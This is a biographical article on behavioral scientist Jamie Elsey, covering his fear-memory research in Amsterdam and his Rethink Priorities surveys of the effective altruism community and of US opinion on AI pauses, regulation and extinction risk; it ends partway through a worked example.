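# Jamie Elsey: behavioral scientist and pollster at Rethink Priorities

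## Training in Amsterdam and the move to survey research

Jamie Elsey is a psychologist who studies public opinion at Rethink Priorities (RP), a research organization that advises charities, funders and policymakers. He publishes as James W. B. Elsey. Much of his work at RP measures what people in the United States and Britain think about the risks of artificial intelligence and about effective altruism. His RP staff profile, *Jamie Elsey*, lists him as a Senior Research Advisor with a PhD in clinical psychology from the University of Amsterdam. In March 2025, RP still listed him as a Senior Behavioral Scientist.

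Rethink Priorities has its roots in effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. The organization says it was founded in 2018 and lists animal welfare, global health, catastrophic risks and AI among its research subjects. Some of the research follows its own agenda, some is commissioned by groups close to EA, and some aims to inform public policy.

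### Fear, memory and propranolol

Elsey arrived in Amsterdam in 2015, spent about five years in Merel Kindt's Emotional Memory Lab, and received his doctorate in April 2020. In the acknowledgments of his thesis, *Fighting against fear* (2020), he thanks Helene Joffe, Eamon McCrory and Essi Viding of University College London and Marc Potenza of Yale among the teachers who prepared him for a PhD. His early publications include a 2014 article with Joffe on free association as a research method, a 2015 brain-imaging study of adolescents with McCrory and Potenza, and a count of the food brands that American children saw on television.

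The thesis starts from the idea that phobias, trauma and addiction are partly disorders of emotional memory, so changing the memory might relieve the disorder. Kindt's lab was interested in doing this through reconsolidation. On this hypothesis, recalling a settled memory can make it unstable for a short time, and the brain must stabilize it again for it to last. A drug that interferes during that time might weaken the memory. The lab used propranolol, a common heart medicine that blocks receptors for adrenaline and noradrenaline.

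Elsey opens his summary with a patient, Joanna, who dreaded being inside an MRI scanner more than the news the scan might bring about her cancer. He had her spend about three minutes in a mock scanner, where she nearly vomited, and then gave her 40 mg of propranolol. A week later she lay calmly in the scanner, and she reportedly fell asleep at her real appointment. The case is striking, but it had no comparison group, and the controlled experiments in the thesis went less well. In one, healthy volunteers watched disturbing film clips and received either propranolol or a placebo. The drug did little to reduce intrusive memories over the following week, though the clips may not have upset people enough for a difference to show.

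In a larger test, *Reconsolidation-based treatment for fear of public speaking* (2020), Elsey, Filmer and colleagues tried to extend an earlier result on fear of spiders. Marieke Soeter and Kindt had briefly confronted fearful people with a live tarantula and then given them propranolol. Most could then touch or even hold a spider, up to a year later. People who took a placebo after the encounter, or the drug without the encounter, did not change. Nobody knew how long a reminder of the fear should last. Laboratory work suggested that a brief reminder can reopen a memory, while a long one (20 to 30 minutes) instead teaches the person something new that competes with it, and one of intermediate length does little.

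So the team varied the length of the speech from 0 to 9 minutes, in one-minute steps, with six people at each length. They recruited 60 students aged 18 to 28, 50 of them women, who feared public speaking but reported no other mental health problem. Each had three minutes to prepare a pitch for an ideal job or a competitive degree course, and then delivered it to a man and a woman who kept neutral expressions. Within five minutes after the speech, four of the six people at each length took 40 mg of propranolol and the other two took a placebo. Neither the students nor the experimenters handing out the pills knew who had received which. Everyone was scheduled to give a second speech, of four and a half minutes, a week later, and to fill in questionnaires after one and three months.

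Fear fell in both groups. Scores on a speaking-anxiety questionnaire that runs from 34 to 170 started at about 138 and had dropped by an estimated 14.5 points at three months. Peak distress during the speech, rated from 0 to 100, fell by about 19 points from the first speech to the second. Propranolol gave no reliable advantage on either measure, at any speech length. The drug did have a physical effect, since heart rate and systolic blood pressure fell further in those who took it. But the body's response to the task did not weaken, as heart rate rose by about 42 beats a minute in the first minute of speaking in both sessions.

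Elsey and colleagues attributed the improvement to placebo effects or practice. They thought the drug had most likely failed because the speech never triggered reconsolidation. Participants found the task slightly worse than they had expected, on average, so it may have confirmed their fears instead of providing the pleasant surprise that was needed. This kind of reasoning can explain away almost any null result, and they wrote that positive clinical results would be needed before anyone could credit it. With only four people on the drug and two on placebo at each speech length, the pilot trial could also easily have missed a benefit confined to, say, three-minute speeches. The overall comparison is more reliable, and the placebo group makes it informative, since without it a fall of 14 points would have looked like a successful treatment. Ten of the 20 placebo participants were added to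 the design only after the trial had begun, because the lab had seen unexpected placebo effects in another study.

By then, Elsey, Van Ast and Kindt (2018) had reviewed the wider field in *Human memory reconsolidation*. They set out criteria for deciding whether reconsolidation is a good explanation of a given result, and applied them to experiments on fears, cravings, learned skills and memory for facts. Many results fitted the hypothesis, but relatively few researchers had run the tests that could distinguish it from rival explanations. One such test is to give the drug without the reminder, as in the spider study. If fear still falls, a reopened memory is not the reason. The three reviewers concluded that the evidence did not establish that reconsolidation occurs in the human brain, though it remained possible.

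Two other papers from these years deal with policy and ethics. In *Manipulating Human Memory Through Reconsolidation* (2016), Elsey and Kindt argued that ethical debate about altering memories should start from what current research can do. In his thesis, Elsey called the alarm among journalists and bioethicists largely overblown. His review *Psychedelic drug use in healthy individuals* (2017) assessed the effects of psychedelics on people without mental health problems and concluded that the risks were too low to justify heavy legal penalties.

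### What people say and what they will bet on

The part of Elsey's thesis closest to his later career is about how to ask questions. Influential theories of phobia hold that people are afraid because they believe something bad will happen, yet most people with phobias admit that their fear makes no sense. Elsey suspected that they hold two views of the danger at once, and that the form of the question determines which one they report.

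In the first of three experiments, 145 psychology students rated how likely various mishaps would be if they themselves met a large spider, climbed a high ladder or had an injection. They then predicted how many of 50 phobic patients would suffer each mishap in a treatment study, with €50 for the most accurate forecaster. Students who feared spiders gave a median likelihood of about 40% that the spider would jump on them, compared with 6% among students with little fear. For the patients, the medians were 6% and 2%. With needles, the median for physical harm was 40% among fearful students and 3% among the others when they judged themselves, but 2% in both groups when they judged patients. One kind of item did not fit this pattern, as both groups thought that the great majority of spider-phobic patients would find the encounter absolutely terrible. The experiment's drawback is that it changed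 both the payment and the person being judged, and people may simply expect worse for themselves than for others.

The next two experiments removed that problem. One had 49 women, 25 of them afraid of spiders, and the other had 48 women, all afraid of spiders. The researchers told each woman that she would stand barefoot beside a large spider and touch it with a brush. She rated the likelihood of five events that an observer could verify, such as the spider running onto her feet. She then divided €100 between two outcomes, that the event she rated most likely would happen or that it would not. She knew that one participant, drawn at random, would receive the amount she had placed on the correct outcome. The group of 49 did this twice, first in another room and then next to the spider. In the group of 48, 23 women did it only in the other room and 25 only next to the spider. Nobody had to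 touch the spider.

The regression coefficients for the first of these experiments imply a typical likelihood rating of about 81 out of 100 for fearful women in the other room and about 40 for the rest, with typical bets on the event of about €42 and €26. The gap in bets was much smaller than the gap in ratings, and the evidence for it was even weaker beside the spider. Among the fearful women, likelihood ratings were related to how frightened they felt and had little to do with how they bet, while among the others, ratings and bets were correlated.

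However, the bets reflect caution as well as belief. Under this payoff rule, a woman who thinks the event 70% likely expects €58 if she splits her money 70:30 and €70 if she stakes everything on it, so someone who only wanted the most money would not split it. Elsey measured general appetite for risk, which was somewhat lower in the fearful group, and found no good evidence that it explained the bets. A later version of the work, *Reality Cheque* (Gangadien, Schrijver and colleagues, 2025), addressed the problem more directly by adding a neutral betting task, on which fearful and non-fearful people used comparable strategies. It also included an experiment with 75 people who could not anchor their bets to earlier likelihood ratings, and the difference in bets disappeared.

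This research covers only young adults and a few specific fears, so it may not apply to opinion polls. It does give a reason to be careful with probabilities people state when their answers have no consequences for them, including the chances of human extinction from AI that Elsey later asked Americans to estimate.

### Joining Rethink Priorities

Elsey was at RP by November 2021. A staff list that RP posted for a public question-and-answer session on the 19th of that month includes him as a Senior Behavioral Scientist working on surveys, in a group with David Moss, the Principal Research Director, who has been his usual co-author since. He had probably moved recently, because *Expectations of objective threats and aversive feelings in specific fears* (2021), which continued the betting work and was published that October, still gave his Amsterdam address. RP had 28 staff in 2021 and expected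 to end the following year with 58 (Rethink Priorities, 2022).

The earliest survey from his time there that appears on his profile dates from April 2022 and asked how many Americans had heard of effective altruism. Polls on AI followed in 2023, and from 2024 the repeated survey called Pulse. Not everything on the list is polling. He built an app, Distributr, that shows how uncertain an estimate of a charity's cost-effectiveness is, and the profile also lists forecasts of cultured meat production and a study for Charity Navigator of whether anyone could score more than 230,000 charities by their impact. (The researchers concluded that the methods they had examined could not.)

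### From a volunteer panel to a national estimate

Elsey's polls have to describe the population of a whole country, which his experiments did not. A trial with 60 students only compares one half of the group with the other. The cheap way to find poll respondents is an opt-in sample, made up of people who volunteered for an online panel. A pollster who instead draws people at random from the population can calculate how far the sample is likely to stray from the truth, but can't rely on that calculation with volunteers.

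Elsey and Moss described their procedure in an appendix to the poll on AI risk that Rethink Priorities funded and ran in June 2023. They recruited 2,503 American adults through the panel company Prolific and paid each £0.60 for about four minutes. The invitation mentioned only a survey about current attitudes, so that it would not especially attract people interested in AI. They excluded those who failed either of two attention checks or did not complete the survey properly, which left 2,407. These precautions improve the quality of the answers but don't make Prolific's members representative of the country, so Elsey uses multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) to adjust for the differences.

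The second half of the name is the easier half. Suppose that 70% of a sample is young, while only 40% of the population is, and that 40% of the young and 60% of the old support some policy. The raw result counts the young too heavily:

0.70 × 40% + 0.30 × 60% = 46%

Poststratification keeps the two rates of support and replaces the sample's shares with the population's:

0.40 × 40% + 0.60 × 60% = 52%

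Nobody has changed an answer, and a minority has become a majority.

A real poll does this with many traits at once. The analyst lists every combination of traits, such as women in Ohio aged 25 to 34 with a degree, estimates support in each group, and averages the estimates, weighting each by the number of adults in that group. In the June 2023 poll, the traits were state and region, age, education, income, sex, race and party. The counts came from the Census Bureau's 2020 American Community Survey. Since that survey has no question about party, Elsey and Moss used a large academic election survey to estimate how party identification is spread across the groups.

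The combinations outnumber the respondents. Fifty states and the District of Columbia, two sexes, six age brackets and five levels of education would already make 3,060 combinations, without counting race, income or party. Most would contain one person or none, and one person's answer is a very unreliable estimate for a whole group.

Multilevel regression addresses this by estimating how each trait is related to the answer across the whole sample, then combining those estimates to produce a figure for each group. The figure for the Ohio women therefore also draws on data from other women, other graduates and other Ohioans. The model also pulls each small group's estimate toward what the rest of the data would predict, and pulls harder the fewer respondents the group has. In a simplified example, if the rest of the data predict 50% support in a state, that prediction might get as much weight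 as 20 respondents. If four of five people there say yes, the raw figure is 80%, but the combined figure is (4 + 10) / (5 + 20), or 56%. If 400 of 500 say yes, the raw figure is still 80%, but the combined figure is (400 + 10) / (500 + 20), or about 79%. The model estimates the prediction's weight, 20 in this example, from how much the states differ, giving the prediction more weight when they are nearly alike and less when they vary a lot.

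Elsey and Moss gave the model each state's Republican vote share in 2020, so it pulls the estimate for a thinly sampled state toward those of states that vote like it, rather than simply toward the national average. This steadies the estimates, but it also makes a small group with truly unusual opinions look more ordinary than it is. Elsey had already used these models, also called hierarchical regressions, in Amsterdam, where he fitted them to repeated answers from the same women. In the polls, the models group respondents by state.

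MRP can correct only for traits that the analyst has measured and can also count in the population. Within each combination of traits, it assumes that people who joined the panel think like people who did not. In the example, suppose older people who join online panels favor the policy more than other older people do, so that support is 60% among older panelists but 50% among all older people. The true national figure is then 0.40 × 40% + 0.60 × 50%, or 46%. The adjusted estimate of 52% is six points too high, and the raw figure was right by luck. A larger sample from the same panel would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number.

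Rethink Priorities supports the method by citing successful election forecasts from unrepresentative samples, which are real evidence for it. But election forecasts can be checked against the result, while estimates of attitudes to AI have no equivalent check. Elsey and Moss did test one possible source of bias, heavy internet use. They could not include it in MRP, but when they included it in a simpler weighting of the sample, the results barely changed. Online polls also cannot reach people who never go online. These people were about 7% of American adults in 2021, so even if their views differed from everyone else's by 50 points, the national figure would shift by only three and a half points. The possible bias from a trait like curiosity about technology cannot be limited in this way, because no census records how many people have it.

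## Surveys of the effective altruism community and of public awareness of it

Elsey has surveyed both effective altruists and the American public. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) requires a count of the population, which the census provides for the American public but nobody has made for effective altruists.

### The EA Survey

The EA Survey began in 2014 as a project of Rethink Charity, according to the community wiki's entry *Effective Altruism Survey*. Rethink Priorities now runs it and publishes the analyses. Most of the work Elsey's team does is for private commissions, so much of it never becomes public, according to Rethink Priorities' *Surveys and Data Analysis*.

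In *Announcing EA Survey 2022*, Moss and Sleegers (2022) posted an open link to the survey on the community's online forum and encouraged readers to share it using a second link that recorded where respondents came from. The questions took about ten minutes. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an organization that supports the community, offered $1,000 for one randomly chosen respondent to give to charity, according to the announcement. The survey stayed open for two months, and 3,567 people completed it (*EA Survey 2022: Demographics*).

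Anyone who saw the survey link could answer, and a daily reader of the forum was more likely to see it than someone who donated once a year. Rethink Priorities compared the 2019 edition with other records of the community and estimated that it had reached about 40% of highly engaged members and a smaller share of the rest. Suppose a community has 2,000 highly engaged members and 4,000 others, and 40% of the first group and 20% of the second answer. The sample then contains 800 of each, so half the respondents are highly engaged, although only a third of the community is. Weighting could correct this if the true shares were known, but even the community's size was uncertain. RP estimated that it had 6,500 active members in 2019, with a 90% interval from 4,700 to 10,000.

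*EA Survey 2022: Geography*, by Elsey and Moss, reports that 35% of respondents lived in the United States, 14% in the UK, 32% in the rest of Europe and 19% in the rest of the world. London was the largest hub, with 7.3% of respondents, followed by the San Francisco Bay Area with 6.2%. The share living outside the US and UK had grown over successive editions of the survey. In the UK, 65.1% of respondents were in the top two of five engagement categories, compared with 55.8% in the US. Average satisfaction with the community was 7.0 out of 10 in both the US and the UK, and 7.4 elsewhere.

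Elsey and Moss warned that local organizers could distort some of these comparisons. About a third of respondents in the US and UK belonged to a local EA group, while some smaller countries had very high membership rates. In a city with 20 group members and 20 other effective altruists, for example, the group's leader might persuade 18 members to take the survey, while only four of the others took it. Membership would then appear to be 82% instead of 50%.

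For each country, they also subtracted the average rating of global health, mental health and other near-term causes from the average rating of causes linked to the long-term future, such as AI risk and biosecurity. The UK leaned somewhat further toward the long term than the US. The researchers cautioned that a positive score did not mean a country put the long-term future first, because respondents everywhere rated global health highly, and the near-term average was lowered mostly by mental health. The scores are therefore useful for comparing countries, but not for judging the overall balance between long-term and near-term priorities.

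While the 2022 survey was open, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had publicly promoted effective altruism, and in December RP and CEA added questions about the crisis. In a forum comment, Elsey examined 951 people who had given satisfaction ratings for before and after the collapse. Satisfaction fell for 43%, stayed the same for 53% and rose for 4%. Most of the falls were of a single point. He summarized the change with the probability of superiority, which usually means the chance that a random person from one group scores higher than a random person from another, with ties counted as half. Here he compared each person's earlier rating with the later one:

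42.7% + ½ × 53.2% = 69.3%

A value of 50% would have meant no overall shift. Elsey advised readers to think about what losing a point would mean to them, rather than use a table to classify the effect as small or large. The calculation leaves out anyone who quit the community over the scandal and did not answer its surveys.

Elsey co-wrote two later reports, *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) and *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* (Elsey and Moss, 2024). The second combined the 2022 answers with a supplementary survey from 2023. Global poverty and AI risk had the highest ratings, closely followed by biosecurity. Elsey is not credited on the corresponding report for 2024, which Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* attributes to Julie Pedersen and Moss. The 2024 survey had about 1,850 respondents. Turnout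 depends on how widely people share the link, so this figure doesn't show that the community shrank. In *EA Survey 2024*, AI risk and global health again ranked highest, and animal welfare had moved up to join biosecurity behind them.

### How many Americans have heard of effective altruism

The members' survey can't show whether the movement attracts certain people or merely reaches them more often. To investigate this, Moss and Elsey surveyed 6,130 American adults on Prolific in April 2022 for Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*. They used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) to produce estimates for subgroups, and also tried conventional survey weights. The two methods gave almost identical national figures.

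The main difficulty was that people claim to recognize things they have never encountered. Anyone who knows the words "effective" and "altruism" can also guess roughly what the phrase means. So Moss and Elsey gave no hint of the subject and began by listing effective altruism among 19 unrelated terms. Respondents who ticked it rated their understanding of it, explained it in their own words and said where they had come across it.

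One coder classified the explanations and a second reviewed them, without seeing the respondents' demographic details. An answer met the "stringent" standard if a person would be very unlikely to write it without having encountered the movement, such as one about using evidence to do the most good with one's donations or career. Vaguer but broadly accurate answers met only the "permissive" standard. Near the end of the survey, respondents saw a list of invented people, and Moss and Elsey excluded the roughly 5% who claimed to have heard of any of them.

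RP later reported in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023) that about 19% of adults would claim to have heard of effective altruism. Moss and Elsey's estimates after the checks were 6.7% by the permissive standard and 2.6% by the stringent one. Even these were probably too high, since 10.4% of those who met the stringent standard ticked "gastronomic realism", an obscure philosophical term, compared with 2.8% of the whole sample. Some of them had probably looked up effective altruism before explaining it. Removing everyone who ticked the obscure term would have lowered both estimates by about a tenth.

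By the permissive standard, 11.7% of people with a graduate degree had heard of effective altruism, compared with 3.7% of those who had only finished high school. Awareness was somewhat lower at ages 18 to 24 than at 25 to 44. The median age of those who had heard of the movement was 37, compared with 27 for its American members, so greater exposure among the young cannot explain why the movement is young. Men were more likely than women to have heard of it, by about three to two on the stringent standard. Recruiting in that proportion would make the community 60% male, but the EA Survey had found that it was about 70% male.

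An earlier survey by RP and CEA, in 2021, covered only US students and was not representative. It suggested that 10–15% of them had heard of effective altruism, while the permissive estimate in 2022 was 7%. The share of students who claimed to know the term was almost the same in both surveys, at 21.9% and 22.8%, so the difference comes mainly from stricter judging of the answers. In the 2022 survey, students were barely more aware of effective altruism than adults in general. The estimate for students at the top 50 universities was only slightly higher, at 7.9%.

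In 2023 the polling company YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism, a figure RP thought extremely unlikely. RP had already run several follow-up polls to test whether the FTX scandal had made the movement better known. In the latest, from October 2023, it estimated that about 16% would claim to know the term, falling to 3% after checks and about 1% on the stricter standard. Over 12% claimed to have heard of "Globally neutral advocacy", a phrase the researchers had made up.

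RP continued the measurements in Pulse, its repeated survey of US adults. Elsey's staff profile lists both waves among his work. The first wave's results are in *Pulse 2024*. According to the credits for the second, he conducted the analyses and wrote the report on effective altruism, which Moss edited and reviewed.

| Survey | Respondents | Claim to have heard of it | Permissive standard | Stringent standard |
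|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 1,300, split between two question formats | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| Pulse, July–September 2024 | 4,890 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |
| Pulse, February–April 2025 | about 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |

The two Pulse waves can be compared because they used the same standards, and Rethink Priorities (RP) found no reliable change between them. The 2022 figures can't be compared directly with Pulse. In Pulse, RP didn't count copied or lightly reworded definitions, and it had added checks after 2022 against people who looked the term up. RP also asked for an explanation only from Pulse respondents who claimed at least a basic understanding, but that probably mattered little, because applying the same condition to the 2022 answers hardly changed the totals.

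Stricter judging of explanations cannot account for the fall in claims to know of effective altruism from 19% to 12%, because people made those claims before they explained anything. Respondents may have become less ready to tick unfamiliar terms, since claims to know "Globally neutral advocacy" also fell, from over 12% in October 2023 to 8% in Pulse. The apparent drop in awareness is therefore poor evidence that Americans have forgotten about effective altruism. All four surveys show that few people know of it, and none shows a large rise in awareness after the FTX scandal.

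Few people know of effective altruism, so their opinions of it are harder to measure. In the first wave of Pulse, 51% of those who met the stringent standard felt positive about it and 38% felt negative. Among everyone who met at least the permissive standard, 70% felt positive and 22% negative. When a reader asked whether people like the movement less the more they know about it, RP replied that the stringent group had only 39 people, and that anyone who linked effective altruism to FTX automatically qualified for it. Nine people in the group had mentioned FTX. All nine felt negative about effective altruism, and they made up more than half of the group's critics. In 2025, between 65% and 70% of those who knew of the movement felt positive about it, depending on the standard, with no reliable change.

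Both waves also showed a short description of effective altruism to people who had not heard of it. The share who responded positively fell from 64% in 2024 to 57% in 2025, with most of the difference shifting to neutral answers. Among Republicans it fell from 59% to 50%. The description was about using evidence to find the best ways of doing good, which few people would object to, and it left out the scandals, so the level of support reflects opinions of the idea more than of the movement. The decline is more informative because both waves used the same wording, though RP considered it small.

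### Distributr and the hepatitis C study

Elsey introduced his app Distributr in *Incorporating and visualizing uncertainty in cost effectiveness analyses*, which he wrote with contributions from Moss. As an example, he used the charity evaluator GiveWell's review of another group's estimate for StrongMinds, a mental health charity. GiveWell had given each input a best guess, an optimistic value and a pessimistic value. For instance, it estimated that about 80% of the reported benefit would remain after allowing for participants who tell researchers what they want to hear, with bounds of 70% and 90%. It then combined all the pessimistic values into a pessimistic total and all the optimistic values into an optimistic total.

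This exaggerates the uncertainty, because independent inputs rarely all go wrong together. Elsey illustrated the problem by adding four quantities, each with a bell-shaped distribution around zero and a 90% range of about −1.6 to 1.6. Adding the four lower bounds and the four upper bounds gives a range twice as wide as the true one:

Adding the bounds: ±4 × 1.645 ≈ ±6.6

True 90% range: ±√4 × 1.645 ≈ ±3.3

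The chance that all four fall in their lowest 5% is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000.

Distributr shows users what different distributions look like, so that they can choose one that matches their beliefs about an input. For the 80% figure, Elsey chose a distribution that stays between 0 and 100%. The app then generates thousands of random values for each input, which the user can combine in a spreadsheet. The calculation for StrongMinds starts with two steps:

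Effect on the person treated = initial effect × social desirability × publication bias × change of context × duration

Effect on the household = effect on the person treated × household benefit × (household size − 1)

Adding the two and converting the sum into units of life satisfaction per $1,000 gives one possible result. Repeating this for every set of random values produces a distribution of results.

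The average barely changed, but GiveWell's method had made the final range up to 2.8 times too wide. A result of 30 units per $1,000 looked quite plausible within GiveWell's bounds but fell in the top 5% of Elsey's distribution. He then compared StrongMinds with two other charities, treating a difference of less than 33% as a tie. StrongMinds did worse than GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, in only 1.2% of the results. The Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, beat StrongMinds in nearly all of them. A single estimate for each charity would give the same ranking but wouldn't show how certain it is.

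Elsey took GiveWell's inputs as given and assumed that its bounds marked 90% ranges. He also treated the inputs as independent, so his range would be too narrow if, for example, a weak study had inflated both the initial effect and its duration. The other two charities had only single figures, so the comparison leaves out most of the uncertainty about them.

Elsey was the third of five authors of *Volunteering for infection* (Eberts, Zimmer-Harwood and colleagues, 2023), a study with 1Day Sooner, a group that represents volunteers in medical trials. The paper drew on trial participants' experience and a survey of 117 potential volunteers for research that would deliberately infect healthy people with hepatitis C. It called for fully public protocols, higher pay and rapid release of results. It proposed paying participants $20,000 for a six-month study, according to Science Chronicle's *Compensation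 to participants in human challenge studies should not incentivise risk-taking* (2025). The University of Oxford's *HIT (Hepatitis C Inoculum Trial)* is a deliberate-infection study of hepatitis C, with up to ten participants enrolling in 2026–27.

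## The 2023 polls on pausing AI, regulation and extinction risk

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems. Within weeks, Elsey and Moss polled Americans about the idea. They based the estimates in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023) on 2,444 adults from the Prolific panel and used MRP to adjust the results to the US population. The published fieldwork dates conflict. The version Rethink Priorities posted on the Effective Altruism Forum gives April 14 in the summary and April 21 in the methods section, while the May 22 PDF gives April 14 throughout.

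### Support for a pause

Elsey and Moss estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause and 25% would oppose it, with 20% neutral and 4% unsure. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose it, and the oldest age group was the most supportive. Political party made no clear difference. Supporters outnumbered opponents in every group they examined.

The polling company YouGov had already found more support than this. In its original question, YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Respondents could take this as a hint about the expected answer. Elsey and Moss therefore wrote only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and added the view of other leaders who disagreed. In a second poll, YouGov also tested its own wording by randomly giving each person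 one of three versions.

| Poll, April 2023 | Respondents | What the question included | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | 20,810 | The letter and its fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, second poll | about a third of 1,000 | No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, second poll | about a third of 1,000 | The letter and its fears | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second poll | about a third of 1,000 | The letter, its fears and its critics | 60% | 20% |
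| Elsey and Moss | 2,444 | "Some" leaders in favor, others against | 51% | 25% |

Elsey and Moss gave YouGov's range as 58–61% and thought their more neutral wording might explain why their own figure was lower. YouGov's experiment is only weak evidence for this, because adding the critics to the question lowered support by one point. But with about 333 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a five-point effect. YouGov also used the same wording in two polls a few days apart, after different preceding questions, and support fell from 69% to 61%. So a poll's timing and the questions around it may matter as much as the wording. Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in all five rows, which is a safer finding than any single percentage.

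### Regulation, benefits and harms

Elsey and Moss also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. They estimated that 70% would say yes and 21% no. Monmouth University (2023) had asked 805 people a very similar question by telephone in January, and found 55% in favor and 41% opposed. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023), a March survey by the polling company Public First, found that 50% supported an FDA-like agency for new AI models. Supporters outnumbered opponents in all three polls, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

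Democrats were more favorable to such an agency than Republicans or independents. Elsey and Moss suggested that party mattered for the agency but not for the pause because an agency meant government involvement, while researchers could pause voluntarily.

The largest difference between Elsey and Moss's results and those of an earlier poll was on whether AI would do more good than harm overall. They estimated that 48% of adults expected more good, 31% expected more harm and 19% expected an even balance. In Monmouth's poll, only 9% expected more good, while 41% expected more harm and 46% expected equal amounts. Elsey and Moss were unsure why the results differed, but noted that Monmouth had polled earlier and interviewed fewer people. Their own survey also offered more gradations of good and harm, so people with a slight leaning did not have to choose the middle. Monmouth had also described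 AI as computers "being able to think for themselves", which might have made people imagine hostile machines.

Sample size and timing can explain little of the difference between the polls. Monmouth's margin of error was only 5.7 points. Its 2015 poll had produced nearly the same answers, so for timing to be the reason, opinion would have had to stay almost unchanged for eight years and then shift sharply within three months. The finer answer scale could explain more of the difference, but not all of it. The share of people in the middle was 27 percentage points lower in Elsey and Moss's poll than in Monmouth's. Even if those 27 points had all gone to the positive side, Monmouth's share expecting more good would have risen only from 9% to 36%, and the share expecting more harm would have stayed at 41%.

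The description of AI and the sample could both plausibly explain the rest. Monmouth drew people at random, mostly from telephone numbers, whereas Prolific's members had signed up to answer surveys on a computer and may like technology more than other people of the same age and education. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list the research group updated until January 2024, includes other polls from 2023 with less optimistic results. In April, 38% of registered voters told Fox News that AI was a good thing for society and 46% that it was a bad thing. In June, YouGov found that 29% expected positive effects and 35% expected negative ones. The 48% is therefore probably too high as a general measure of American optimism about AI.

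### Worry and extinction

YouGov had found that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Elsey and Moss pointed out that a "concerned" person might think extinction is likely, think it would be terrible, or feel anxious about it. So they asked separate questions, including how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves or on society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, 21% a fair amount, and fewer than 10% more than that.

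YouGov's results give another reason to distrust the 46%. Earlier in the same poll, YouGov had asked about human extinction without naming a cause, and only 43% were at least somewhat concerned. YouGov concluded that mentioning a possible cause makes people more likely to report concern. Daily worry is a stricter measure, but Elsey and Moss had no comparable figures for other issues, and Americans may not spend much of their day worrying about nuclear war either.

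People who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to worry more, and this link was stronger than the one between worry and belief in extinction from AI. Elsey and Moss suggested that people find it easier to imagine losing a job than the end of humanity, or simply that the question about good and harm captures every kind of concern at once. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) later argued that talking to the public directly about existential risk would not build the movement needed to demand action on AI.

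Elsey and Moss estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. YouGov had found that 44% considered it at least somewhat likely, but the question gave no time limit, so some respondents may have been thinking of the distant future.

Some people might hide a belief that AI is likely to cause human extinction for fear of seeming unhinged, and others might profess it for fear of seeming naive. To check for this, Elsey and Moss asked respondents to estimate what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, while 9% of respondents said they thought so themselves. Either respondents slightly understated their own belief or they overestimated other people's, but the data could not show which.

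Few people saw AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. When they had to pick one cause, an estimated 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI, which came last of the five named causes, behind asteroid impact. Because they could pick only one, AI would have scored zero even if everyone had considered it the second most likely. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a survey from the same month in which 300 Prolific members listed three possible causes in their own words. Of these, 12% included AI or something like it, three times the share who chose AI when limited to one cause.

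### The CAIS statement

In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent AI researchers and industry figures signed it. Elsey and Moss surveyed the public about the statement on June 2 and 3. They posted the results from 2,407 adults on June 22 as *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*.

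They estimated that 59% of adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. They also asked whether people supported it, varying which question came first, and found 58% in support and 22% opposed. Adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, though a majority of them agreed. According to AI Impacts, YouGov found that month that 55% agreed and 18% disagreed, and a July poll of voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for caution, found that 70% agreed and 11% disagreed.

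This is compatible with AI ranking last in April, because a person can think AI deserves attention alongside nuclear war and still consider nuclear war the greater danger.

For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Moss and Willem Sleegers then recruited 1,101 new respondents from Prolific and analyzed the written reasons of the 342 who disagreed. The most common reason, given in 36% of answers, was that other problems, often climate change, mattered more. Another 23.4% of answers rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said that AI was not a threat yet. (The 7.9% figure in a Rethink Priorities press release is the share who gave this last reason together with other priorities.) Younger people were more likely than older ones to mention other priorities (43.3% against 27.8%), which may help explain the disagreement among young adults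 in the main poll. Many people objected specifically to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, so some of them might still favor action on AI. The sample was unweighted, and people do not always know the real reasons for their opinions.

### Percentages for extinction

In June, Elsey and Moss asked respondents to give the probability that AI would lead to human extinction by 2100 as a number from 0 to 100%, instead of a phrase. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. An estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero.

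Ten invented answers show how these figures can all describe the same people:

0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 20, 30, 50, 70, 80

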